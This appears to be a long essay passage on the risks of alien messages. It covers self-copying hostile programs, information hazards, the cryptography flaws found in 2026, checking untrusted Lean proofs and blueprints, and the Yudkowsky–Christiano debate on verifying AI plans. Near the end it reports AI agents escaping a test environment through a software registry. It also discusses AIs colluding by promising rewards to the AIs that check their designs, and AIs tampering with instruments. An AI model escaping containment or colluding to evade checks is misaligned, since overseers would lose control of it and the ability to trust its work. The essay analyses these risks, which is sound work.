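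The copies might also deteriorate. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a research review, reports a similar dispute about self-replicating space probes. The usual objection is that copying errors would make the probes evolve away from rapid growth. The reply is that a very successful mutant would replace the older probes and continue the growth.

Messages have an advantage here because a computer can use check bits to copy a file almost perfectly. Running the program is more likely to fail than copying it, since it has to take over a different civilization each time. A changed program that stopped transmitting would produce no more copies, while one that transmitted more would spread. This supports the reply about mutants, but only by explaining why copying might continue. A sender who wanted outposts or scientific data could still get neither.

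### Would dangerous messages outnumber harmless ones?

Turchin uses the replication cycle to argue that a message from space is more likely to be malicious than one might expect. People spend less than a million dollars on METI, about one hundred-millionth of their resources. A converted civilization would spend most of its energy on sending, as organisms spend much of theirs on reproduction. Turchin concludes that it would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If the Galaxy contained ten million healthy civilizations and one converted one, a signal would be equally likely to come from either kind.

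The figure for people is reasonable, since the world economy produces roughly 100 trillion dollars a year. The factor of ten million then means that the converted civilization uses a tenth of its resources for sending. If it used most of them, the factor would be at least 50 million. Turchin's earlier version of the argument gives a factor of only a million, but it wrongly starts from what people spend on SETI, which is the cost of listening rather than sending.

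A converted civilization could also have far more energy available. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and Turchin's program would try to capture it. The message's reach would also depend on how the program used that power. A single beacon with ten million times the power would be detectable about 3,200 times as far away, in a volume some 30 billion times as large.

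So the estimate for converted civilizations may well be too low. The estimate for healthy ones is much weaker, because it assumes they all behave roughly as people have since the 1960s. If one healthy civilization in a million put a tenth of its resources into broadcasting, Turchin's ten million healthy civilizations would include ten of these, and their harmless messages would outnumber the malicious ones by ten to one.

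Such enthusiasts are not hard to imagine. The Space Review's *Interstellar communication using microbial data storage* argues that propaganda is the most likely content of a broadcast to strangers who may never answer. Its example is the Gideons, who leave Bibles in hotel rooms.

Turchin's argument that converted civilizations multiply is better than the one from spending figures. If a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one enter a body, the dangerous kind will soon number in the trillions, while there will still be only a million of the others. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, also expect replicating messages to dominate for this reason.

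Selection favours messages that get copied, whether or not they do harm. An encyclopedia that ended with a request to pass it on could also spread. Turchin considers a program that builds one powerful transmitter beyond Pluto and otherwise leaves people alone. He argues that it would be outcompeted, because people might later destroy the transmitter and a rival program that used all the solar system's matter and energy could send a stronger signal.

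Those reasons seem sound for programs that compete on power. Many viruses do well without killing their hosts, but they need living hosts to carry them, and a program with its own machines wouldn't need people. Selection does work against messages that only destroy, such as Turchin's plutonium recipe, which would leave nobody to send it on.

There may also have been little time for selection to work. Turchin supposes that civilizations are about 100 million light-years apart and that the earliest appeared 5 billion years ago. That allows at most 50 rounds of copying, even if a suitable victim is always ready when the signal arrives. If the signal had to wait another 400 million years each time, there would be only ten rounds.

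Turchin adds that selection should favour the strongest signals, so astronomers might expect to see many of them from different sources, but they don't. The argument is about what share of received messages would be malicious, and gives no reason to think that people will receive one.

### Signals against ships

A civilization that can send ships has less need to trick anyone. The benefit of also sending a signal depends mainly on how fast its ships are.

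Suppose a civilization starts transmitting and launching ships at the same moment, and its ships spread outward at speed *v*. After a time *t*, its signals have filled a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light, and its ships have filled one of radius *vt*. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the larger sphere that signals have reached and ships have not is

1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

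| Speed of the ships | Share of the sphere with signals but no ships | Chance that signals have reached a place without ships, if ships fill half of space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| 0.99*c* | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The probability that Earth is in range of such a signal depends on how many expanding civilizations there are, and is zero if there are none, so the middle column does not show it. No ships have taken over the solar system, so the relevant places are the ones that ships haven't reached.

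The last column gives an example in which many civilizations start at random places and their ships have filled half of space. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, each civilization's signals fill a sphere with eight times the volume of the one its ships fill. The signals therefore miss only (1/2)⁸ of space, or 1/256. Since the ships miss 1/2, signals have reached all but one in 128 of the places without ships.

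In a reply to a reader, Turchin used the figure for 0.8*c* to conclude that signals were about twice as effective as ships for conquering space. Another reader called this quite an overstatement. A signal has no effect on the billions of planets where nobody is listening, while a self-replicating probe could use the material of almost any planetary system. The formula measures where a message could arrive, not how much territory it would gain.

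The sender could use both a signal and ships. One reader objected that a signal arriving just before the ships would warn any powerful civilization to prepare for them, so an attacker might prefer to send no signal. Turchin describes another way to combine the two, in which a signal wins a few outposts in a distant galaxy and the outposts then build ships to take the rest.

The usefulness of the attack therefore depends on whether ships can travel at nearly the speed of light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, researchers who have studied travel between galaxies, argue that they could. Their designs include fusion rockets that would travel at about 80 per cent of light speed and more ambitious probes that would reach 99 per cent. Turchin accepts that near-light travel would make the attack useless, because the aliens would arrive at almost the same time as the first news of them.

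Turchin and Denkenberger say the ships might be much slower, because gas and dust between the stars could damage them and they would need time to speed up, slow down and build copies of themselves. Energy is also a problem, since reaching 0.99*c* takes about 4.7 times as much as reaching 0.9*c* for the same mass. The higher speed would, however, let ships reach most of the region that only signals could otherwise reach.

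Turchin and Denkenberger assume that travel near the speed of light is possible, but they also count a malicious message among the biggest risks from aliens. Both claims can be right only if most expanding civilizations travel well below the speed their technology allows, or if "near" can mean fairly far below the speed of light. The region that a civilization's signals have reached but its ships have not is sizeable at 0.9*c* but almost disappears at 0.99*c*.

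### The empty sky

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors try to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet if it lacks at least one of these features. Their model starts from the fact that humans seem to have appeared early, since many stars will shine for trillions more years. Loud civilizations could explain this, because any civilization that finds the universe empty must have evolved before loud ones filled it.

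If the model is right, expanding civilizations exist, which is the condition Turchin's argument most depends on. But Hanson and colleagues also infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Slower ones would be visible long before they arrived, some covering a larger area of sky than the full Moon, and nobody has seen one. The faster a civilization expands, the less time there is between the arrival of its messages and its own arrival.

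This inference assumes that people would notice an occupied region of space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing much that a telescope could see. If so, the lack of visible expansion is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

Quiet machines do little to support the idea of a malicious message, however, because a sender who wants victims has to be noticed. Astronomers can see quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, across most of the observable universe. A bright quasar gives off only about a hundred times as much light as a whole galaxy, so a civilization that controlled many galaxies could make a beacon as easy to see. Sky surveys don't cover everything, and dust hides some of the sky, but astronomers should probably have found such a beacon by now.

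Suppose a converted civilization used only one star like the Sun and broadcast a tenth of its output in all directions on one narrow radio channel. Recent searches with large dishes can detect about 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre, so they could pick up the signal from more than 500 million light-years away. The dishes would have to point the right way and cover the right frequency, and searches have tried only a small fraction of the combinations. Still, according to the selection argument, dangerous messages are common because their senders have enormous power, and that power makes it harder to explain why nobody has noticed the messages.

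### A signal meant for a particular stage

One possible explanation is that the sender wants recipients to find the signal only after they have powerful computers. When Karl Jansky detected radio waves from the Milky Way in 1932, nobody had an electronic computer. If he had found an alien program instead, people would have had years to study it before they could run it, and they might have worked out what it was for and agreed not to run it.

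Making the signal faint is a poor way to do this, because its strength at the receiver depends on distance. A signal that is just too weak for Jansky's receiver at 1,000 light-years is a hundred times stronger at 100 light-years and a hundred times weaker at 10,000. Spreading the signal over a wide band would work better, because finding the spreading pattern would take a lot of computing power, more or less regardless of distance.

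This explanation fits the lack of detected signals but conflicts with the selection argument's prediction that louder signals get found and copied more often. The sender would have to accept fewer discoveries in return for a higher chance of success with each one, and nobody knows whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

It also risks making the idea impossible to test, because a supporter can explain a failed search by saying that people have not yet reached the right stage. But that stage is limited, since the signal should become detectable after people can run the program and before they have an AI that could recognise it as a trap. If people search thoroughly throughout that period and find nothing, the explanation has failed for senders within range.

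Other versions can't be tested. A comment inserted in Turchin's earlier draft suggests that senders might have blocked every signal around the solar system so that people would feel lonely and welcome the first one they heard. Any silence would be consistent with this idea. Turchin replies that the senders are probably more than 1,000 light-years away and don't yet know that humans exist.

### The short period when the trick can work

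Turchin calls a civilization naive if it has radio telescopes and computers but no advanced AI, and expert if it has an AI that can recognise the attack. He thinks the naive period typically lasts only a few decades. If the human one began with Jansky's radio astronomy, it has already lasted longer than that. In an earlier draft, Turchin expected it to end around 2030, which would make it about a century long.

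A century is still very short for a sender who has to guess when it will come. According to The Space Review, oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for about 500 million years, but people have been able to receive a signal for only about 50 years. By its estimate, a transmitter aimed at a planet with life would therefore have about a 1 in 10 million chance of sending at the right time. With a million transmitters aimed at a million such planets, the chance that at least one was sending at the right time would be about 10 per cent. At a gigawatt each, they would use 1,000 terawatts, around 50 times as much power as humanity uses.

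This objection to sending is much weaker for a converted civilization, for which 1,000 terawatts would be about one part in 400 billion of the output of a star like the Sun. It could also keep transmitting for as long as the star lasted, so the signal would already be there when any civilization that arose within range entered its naive period. The recipients would still have to point a large dish at the right star and listen at the right frequency. The short window can make each round of the cycle very long, but it doesn't prevent the cycle.

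The article's own solution is to send bacteria, each carrying about 60 kilobytes of data in its DNA. They would multiply when they reached a suitable planet and could remain there until a species evolved that could read the data. The message would copy itself without needing a civilization. It would also be extremely slow, because bacteria pushed out by starlight would take about 100,000 years to travel ten light-years.

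### Victims that never become rivals

The chain needs many naive civilizations, or the wait for each new victim will be too long. But a naive civilization that survives should eventually build its own AI and ships. If most did, expanding civilizations would be common, and the nearest would be close enough for its ships to arrive soon after its signals, so it would gain very little by sending a deceptive message.

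Turchin supposes that most naive civilizations die out before they can expand, which would explain how they could be common enough to serve as victims but rarely last long enough to compete. If so, finding such a message would be bad news even if nobody ran it, because it would be evidence that civilizations like ours usually don't survive.

Turchin describes two situations in which all the conditions could hold. In one, interstellar travel is impossible and AI never gets far beyond human level, so the many civilizations in our Galaxy try to influence each other by radio. In the other, AI is very powerful but ships reach only 0.1 to 0.5*c*, and civilizations the size of galaxies are about 100 million light-years apart. A signal would then arrive 100 to 900 million years before the ships.

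Self-replicating machines could spread through the Galaxy in a few million years even at modest speeds, yet nobody has stopped humans from developing. Turchin takes this as evidence that there are no attackers in our Galaxy. Attackers in other galaxies would need extraordinarily powerful transmitters, perhaps ones that control the light from a galaxy's centre, and Turchin admits that anyone who could build those might also be able to build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. Turchin thinks these considerations make an attack much less likely, but not impossible.

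### If the first such message came from Earth

Turchin considers it obvious that Earth could become a source of these messages once people have built their own AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online essay, proposes that while people still control their radio transmitters, they warn other civilizations that a dangerous AI might soon take over the Earth. They would also advise those civilizations not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they had somehow verified that no such AI was in charge.

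The warning would stay ahead of anything the AI sent later, because both would travel at the speed of light. If the recipients took the advice, the AI would have to send ships. Over a distance *d*, ships travelling at speed *v* arrive *d*/*v* − *d*/*c* later than a signal. The essay's example is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Ships travelling at 0.9*c* would give anyone there about 280,000 years to prepare, and ships at 0.99*c* would give them about 25,000.

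According to the essay, the warning might also help people on Earth. An AI deciding whether to seize power would have slightly less to gain if it could not expand by radio, so it might be less willing to take the risk. The message could propose a rule that civilizations treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well. An AI that expected to meet aliens who followed this rule would have a reason to keep people alive.

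Readers of the essay raised several objections. One was that the warning would help only civilizations at about our own stage, which lasts a couple of centuries at most, because older ones would already understand the danger. The author accepted that any one message was very unlikely to help, but thought the low cost and huge possible benefit could still justify sending it. Another reader thought the warning might make an AI hurry. It might also give aliens the idea of building an AI, reveal our position, or make other civilizations distrust us if our own AI turned out well.

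The essay suggests using existing transmitters, and one reader asked whether they could reach Andromeda at all. With a megawatt of power and two Arecibo-sized dishes, the limit is one bit every 11 hours. At that rate, the compressed version of CosmicOS would take about 250 years to send, and the warning would come after that. A supporter replied that an advanced civilization would have much larger receivers. An antenna with a thousand times the area would cut the 250 years to three months, and the beam would be about 300 light-years wide when it arrived, covering many stars. But the civilizations with such antennas probably need the warning least.

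The recipients would also have trouble knowing which messages to believe. An AI that had taken over the Earth could announce that the danger had passed, or that the first message was the real trap. The safest advice to send would be a rule that doesn't depend on trusting anybody on Earth, such as never running a program from a stranger. The recipients could learn this rule by reading the warning, without running any code.

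## Dangerous knowledge instead of code

People who refused to run anything from a message could still learn something dangerous by reading it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) examines this kind of danger. The term "information hazard" covers only true information, but false information can also do damage, for example by scaring people away from a safe drug.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom names more than 30 kinds of information hazard, of which three matter most for a message from space. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or proof that something can be done, which may be all that a "suitably prepared developer" needs even without details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Pointing out an especially effective way to do harm saves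 an attacker a long search through the alternatives.

Dangerous data can cause harm only if recipients receive it almost without errors and understand it. An idea can get through a much worse connection. If a picture showed a suitcase-sized machine lighting a city, and people believed it, physicists would learn that such a machine is possible even if nobody could read the plans. A message needs even less information to draw attention to a subject. If a primer spent a tenth of its length on one obscure chemical reaction, chemists would start experiments to find out why.

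In an online discussion, *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, one contributor tentatively suggests that merely knowing about aliens might be an information hazard. The contributor argues that people can't unlearn such knowledge, which might be a reason to postpone the search until somebody understands the risks better. But almost no discovery can be undone, so the same argument would apply to nearly all of them.

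### A discovery that anyone could use

In a later paper on the "vulnerable world" hypothesis (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know that before they studied the problem. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made a weapon that powerful at home, civilization might not have survived the discovery.

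The danger depends on society as well as the technology. In Bostrom's account, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use such a weapon. If one person in ten million would, that is about 800 people worldwide. The hypothesis is that if these conditions last, continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely.

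An alien encyclopedia would give people thousands of discoveries at once. If one discovery in 100,000 would by default destroy the civilization that made it, a message with 10,000 new discoveries would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one of these. People might have made the same discoveries anyway over several centuries, so the message would add to the danger mainly by leaving them less time to prepare. It might also describe defences.

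The senders survived long enough to transmit, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a civilization can have this knowledge and live. But they may be much better than humans at controlling each other, or they may have died out soon after they built the transmitter.

### Devices, biology and bad news

In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman discuss harmful information. Besides a computer virus, they mention a message that leads people to do something that seems harmless but turns out to be destructive, such as building a dangerous device. They list this under unintentional harm, although their example has a malicious sender. They don't estimate how likely these harms are, but they recommend at least some care in analysing signals.

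A well-meaning sender could also cause harm by accident. Aliens who described a coal stove might not mention carbon monoxide if the gas didn't hurt them. A reader of Schneier's blog compared giving away a dangerous technology to giving a child a hand grenade with no warning.

Baum and his co-authors also imagine senders who describe their own biology so that people can protect themselves against alien diseases. People might use the description to create a disease, deliberately or not. Yet the paper also recommends seeking out this kind of information, because a new disease spreads much faster than anyone can develop a cure. That advice makes sense if the aliens are likely to visit. If they never leave home, their diseases can reach Earth only if somebody here makes them, and the description would create that risk.

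An alien germ like the virus in *Pluribus* probably wouldn't infect people. General methods for altering organisms would be more worrying, since they might work on germs that already infect people. Bostrom notes that the genomes of several extremely dangerous viruses are public and that machines for making DNA keep improving, so people already face a version of this problem.

The third possibility in the paper is that contact demoralises people. The paper notes that contact with modern societies has usually led to the demise of stone-age ones, and says that even friendly aliens who let people take or leave their knowledge could have this effect. Considerate aliens might therefore reveal themselves gradually. But those stone-age societies often also lost most of their people to disease and their land to settlers. A message would bring neither, so the comparison is weak evidence of what knowledge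 does by itself.

The paper treats harm to people whose beliefs require humans to be unique as a lesser concern. It argues that if aliens exist, those beliefs are already wrong, and a detection only reveals this. But in an example from Bostrom, a dying woman's son has been killed in a distant war, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives too late for her to read, she dies in peace. The letter can hurt her even though her son is already dead, and news about aliens could hurt people in the same way.

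Still, a demoralising message would be catastrophic only if it made people stop looking after their society, perhaps by giving good evidence that civilizations like ours nearly always die out. People might instead respond to such evidence by trying harder to survive.

### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

Another of Schneier's readers suggested in 2018 that aliens could cause serious trouble without malice by sending the answers to some hard mathematical problems. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very slow to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product if they are large enough. Anyone with a fast method could read messages whose encryption depends on this difficulty.

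Mathematics would suit a sender who knew nothing about humans, since prime numbers are the same everywhere. The recipients could test and use the method on computers they already own.

Something similar happened in 2026 without an interstellar message. In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a programming mistake won't remove them.

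The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, and they haven't named the algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish their own move in several years and now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027.

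The weaknesses don't seem to be an emergency. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the US through classified channels. The agency called it new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Before the announcement, and without inside knowledge, Schneier (2026) stressed in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result cryptographers would publish is very different from one that breaks real traffic.

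Although the methods were kept secret, every capable mathematician, and everyone with a capable AI, learned from the announcements that there was something to find. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) describes how rumours went from vague to specific within days, and asks what they would mean for one widely used type of encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understood that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy, which left everyone else to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". Investors also had to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared.

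Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. But complete silence would have left organisations little reason to hurry. The companies and governments had to reveal enough to make people change their encryption, and doing so also encouraged attackers to look for the weaknesses.

### Few holders and a known remedy

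This approach was possible because very few people had the findings, and because a replacement for the weak cryptography already existed. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, explains that cryptographers design their systems knowing they may become obsolete. They had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and Martin reports that about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

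Even so, secrecy only buys time. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, who devised it for quantum computers, shows how much time is enough. Suppose that information has to stay secret for *x* years, that replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and that attackers will have a working method in *z* years. Some of the information is at risk if

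*x* + *y* > *z*,

because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If medical records must stay private for 20 years, the replacement takes one year and attackers need five, a record sent just before the replacement will be readable for the last 16 of its 20 years.

With a repeating signal from space, *z* could be very short. One participant in *X-risks of SETI and METI?* predicts that if people know aliens are sending information, everybody will try to download it. The first group to decode a dangerous result would be the only one to have it until a second group decoded it too, which could take fairly long if the signal were faint. Nobody could withdraw the message, and destroying every copy on Earth would achieve little while the transmission continued.

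The recipients also wouldn't know what they had until they had decoded it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what their models could do to cryptography. And there might be no replacement ready, in which case *y* has no known limit. If a message broke the post-quantum standards as well, people might have to go back to delivering secret keys by courier, which would be slow and extremely expensive. But civilization managed without internet banking until the 1990s, so this would be much less harmful than a method of mass killing with no known defence.

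### Whether people could use what they learned

One objection is that advanced knowledge is useless without the industry to apply it. Wright and colleagues imagined medieval scholars with a nuclear textbook, for example. Bostrom's phrase "suitably prepared developer" also implies that an unprepared one would fail.

The objection works well against exotic machines, because a design that needs an unknown material, made in a factory that needs other unknown materials, is safe for a long time. The objection doesn't work against mathematics, which needs only computers, and it is fairly weak against biology, since companies already make DNA to order. A sender who wanted to do harm could choose something simple, and a complete encyclopedia would include knowledge at every level of difficulty.

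Another comment on Schneier's blog proposes sending instructions for gunpowder to the Romans, who could have made it, and predicts that their society wouldn't have lasted a generation. That seems too pessimistic, since Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by the ninth century and Chinese society survived. Recipients can sometimes survive using foreign knowledge, particularly if its effects are local.

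The need for industry also limits how many people could misuse a discovery. If a weapon takes a national programme to build, a few dozen governments have to restrain themselves, which is difficult but much easier than restraining 800 unknown individuals.

### Messages that destroy their readers

A message that only destroys its readers leaves nobody to pass it on, so it is unlikely to become common by copying. Baum and his co-authors note that germs likewise tend to die out if they kill their hosts too quickly.

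However, a transmitter doesn't need a host the way a germ does. One hostile civilization with a durable beacon could send the same deadly instructions for millions of years without any help from its victims. The number of such messages would depend on how many civilizations were willing to send them, so the objection is a reason to expect fewer of them but doesn't rule them out.

It is weaker still against an encyclopedia that destroys some of its readers. Suppose that a fraction *d* of recipients destroy themselves before they can send anything, and that each survivor creates *R* new senders on average. The message keeps spreading, at least on average, if

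(1 − *d*) × *R* > 1.

If nine recipients in ten die and each survivor creates 20 new senders, the number of senders still doubles with every round. The survivors might pass on the encyclopedia out of gratitude, without knowing that the others had died.

### Warnings that might be lies

Baum and his co-authors mention a more hopeful possibility, taken from Sagan, that benevolent aliens might use their first message to explain how to avoid a technological catastrophe. A hostile sender could imitate such a message. One of the baits Turchin describes is a false warning that gets people to build something. A false warning could also stop them from building something, depriving them of a useful technology or keeping a future rival weak.

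Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss if people ignore a true warning, and *B* the benefit they give up if they obey a false one. Obeying is better on average if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If the threatened loss is a thousand times the benefit, people should obey even if they think there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the warning is true. A liar could easily exploit this by making the threat as large as necessary, so recipients should treat the size of a threat as a reason for suspicion.

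An honest sender of such a warning could explain the danger using physics that people can check. People could postpone the technology while they checked, which would be better than obeying the warning for ever or ignoring it. They would lose far less by postponing it for ten years than by giving it up. A prohibition without reasons would deserve much less trust, although even an honest sender might be mistaken or describe a danger that affects only its own kind.

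If the warning were true, publishing it would create an attention hazard by showing anyone who wanted a catastrophe where to look, but keeping it secret would prevent most scientists from checking it.

Artificial intelligence would be an obvious subject for a false warning. Turchin thinks a civilization with its own advanced AI could recognise a malicious program, so a sender who relied on such programs would have a reason to discourage people from building advanced AI. An honest sender might also advise against building it, because AI had destroyed the sender's neighbours. People could still judge the arguments in the warning without deciding whether to trust the sender, and they have already thought of many of those arguments themselves.

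## Acting on blueprints that nobody can check

A design from a more capable mind is harder to judge than an argument, because people may not understand how the design works. Recipients of an alien blueprint would have this problem, and people who use advanced AI already do. Whether they can use a design without trusting its source depends mostly on what they can check beforehand and whether they can undo a mistake.

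### Answers that are easy to check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can confirm the result with pencil and paper in under an hour, and the check would be just as reliable if a hostile alien had supplied the factors.

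Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why such answers need no trust. The claim that a number has factors says that something exists, so one example settles it. In symbols, it has the form

∃*w* *R*(*a*, *w*),

which means that some answer *w* to the problem *a* passes the check *R*. Here *a* is the number, *w* is the pair of factors and *R* is the multiplication. A claim of safety says that something never happens: no input, however strange, makes the machine do harm. One failure refutes it, but a thousand successful tests don't prove it, because the next test might fail.

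A mathematical proof can also be easy to check if it is written in a language such as Lean, whose software tests every step against fixed rules of logic. In November 2026, a Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. People announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found this one with the company's AI model Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, the proof is about 17 million lines long. There is no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

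Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they established:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Lean's mathematical library, and experts have vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people got the same result.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
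- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs written in different languages.

Mathematicians could therefore be confident of the theorem before anybody understood the argument, and without trusting Claude. A proof in ordinary prose depends much more on readers to check it. At about the same time, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which also set out to prove the hypothesis. Readers went through it with the help of AI models and reported problems within hours.

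### What a verified proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a statement follows from its definitions, but people have to read the definitions to find out what the statement means. For convenience, Lean's library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. Mathematicians who use Lean know about this, but a newcomer could easily misread the result.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because experts knew the definitions well. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue of AI-written proofs, published in October 2026, listed its formal statements as unchecked. An alien proof would be even harder to check because it might use ideas that no human had defined. A sender could supply a flawless proof that a reactor never overheats, but define "overheat" as reaching a temperature above the building's melting point.

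The checking software can also have flaws. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed four that could have let it accept an invalid proof. AI had helped find all four, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Using several independent checkers greatly reduces this risk. A distant sender wouldn't know about flaws in Lean, but could send its own checker with a flaw built in, so the recipients should write their own.

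Even a correct result may not be safe to publish. A fast factoring method, for example, would pass every check and still threaten encryption. Torres reports that Alpöge faced a constraint on the timing of the announcement and had discussed that constraint with Anthropic's leadership. Lean makes it easier to check a result in private, because a few people with computers can do what would otherwise take many expert readers, but it can't help anybody decide when to release the result.

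### Designs that work but have other effects

In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in a new refrigerator gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. The gas cooled refrigerators well, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this kind break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Midgley hadn't hidden anything, but for 44 years nobody had known to test for this effect.

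An alien blueprint could easily have the same problem. Suppose a message contains a recipe for a medicine, and the medicine cures all 3,000 people in a trial without seriously harming any. It could still seriously harm one person in 1,000, because at that rate the trial would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of showing no cases. If a billion people then took the medicine, it would seriously harm about a million of them at that rate.

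That calculation assumes the harm occurs at random. A hostile designer could make the harm depend on a condition that no trial would include, such as 20 years of use or half the population taking the medicine at once.

A proof of safety would help only if it described the world correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment through a software registry. The environment's testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other computers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety based on the testers' description would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

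### Designs that allow no second try

An accident while testing something that copies itself, such as the virus in *Pluribus*, can release it before anyone decides to use it, and a tiny sample is as dangerous as a large one. If the number of infected people doubled every day, one laboratory infection would become more than 8 billion in 33 days.

A machine that doesn't copy itself could be just as irreversible if switching it on did enough damage. (The builders in *Contact* could find out what their machine did only by using it.)

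A program can give answers that are easy to check and still be dangerous to run. If an alien program factored large numbers, people could confirm each answer by multiplying, but they would not learn what else the program was doing. They would be much safer with a list of factors than with the program. Similarly, the Lean check showed that Claude's proof was correct but did not show whether Claude was safe.

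### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checking

AI researchers disagree about how far people can rely on checking when the designer is much more capable than they are. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspecting an advanced AI's plan whether it will turn out well. The AI can consider options people would never think of, and the plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. An AI whose plan had effects people could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than humans in the relevant field.

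Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Given the complete design, people in the thirteenth century could have built one and felt the cold air without understanding why it was cold, because that depends on physical laws they didn't know. Neither they nor the engineers of 1930 could have predicted what the gas inside would do to the ozone layer.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in almost every field of practical research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with one. Developers could also use AIs to find flaws in other AIs' proposals.

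Yudkowsky expects this to fail once the AIs are capable enough to make deals with each other. An AI that designed a dangerous machine might promise half the universe to the AI checking the design. Christiano replies that early AIs will probably be too messy to understand each other's code well enough for such deals. Developers also wouldn't have to rely on what the AIs wanted, since they could keep searching until they found an AI that raised compelling objections.

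Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky's claim is about plans powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AIs, so the fact that people can check a number's factors doesn't refute it. Christiano agrees that people will have to get some things right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also accepts that an AI might tamper with instruments in ways people couldn't recognise even after very long study, and that some harmful actions have no effects people could recognise for years. They mainly disagree about how much people can achieve with plans they can test and correct before they have to rely on one they can't.

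Christiano is surely right about most research, but in most research the designers want their designs to work. Suppose that inspectors pass one bad design in 1,000. That may be good enough when the bad designs are honest mistakes. But a hostile designer who could predict the inspectors' decisions could generate a million bad designs, find the thousand or so that would pass, and submit the worst of those. An inspector's record with honest designers is therefore weak evidence of how well the inspector would do against a capable liar.

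The AI proofs of 2026 support Christiano's general point, but they come from the field where checking works best. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, which is about using AI for AI safety research, also stresses that some parts of that research are easier to evaluate than others.

In late 2026 Christiano was not optimistic about controlling AI far more capable than people. The interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better grading of AI work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. This is consistent with the 2022 argument, because checking can be much easier than inventing and still be too hard.

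### Rebuilding it, or starting small

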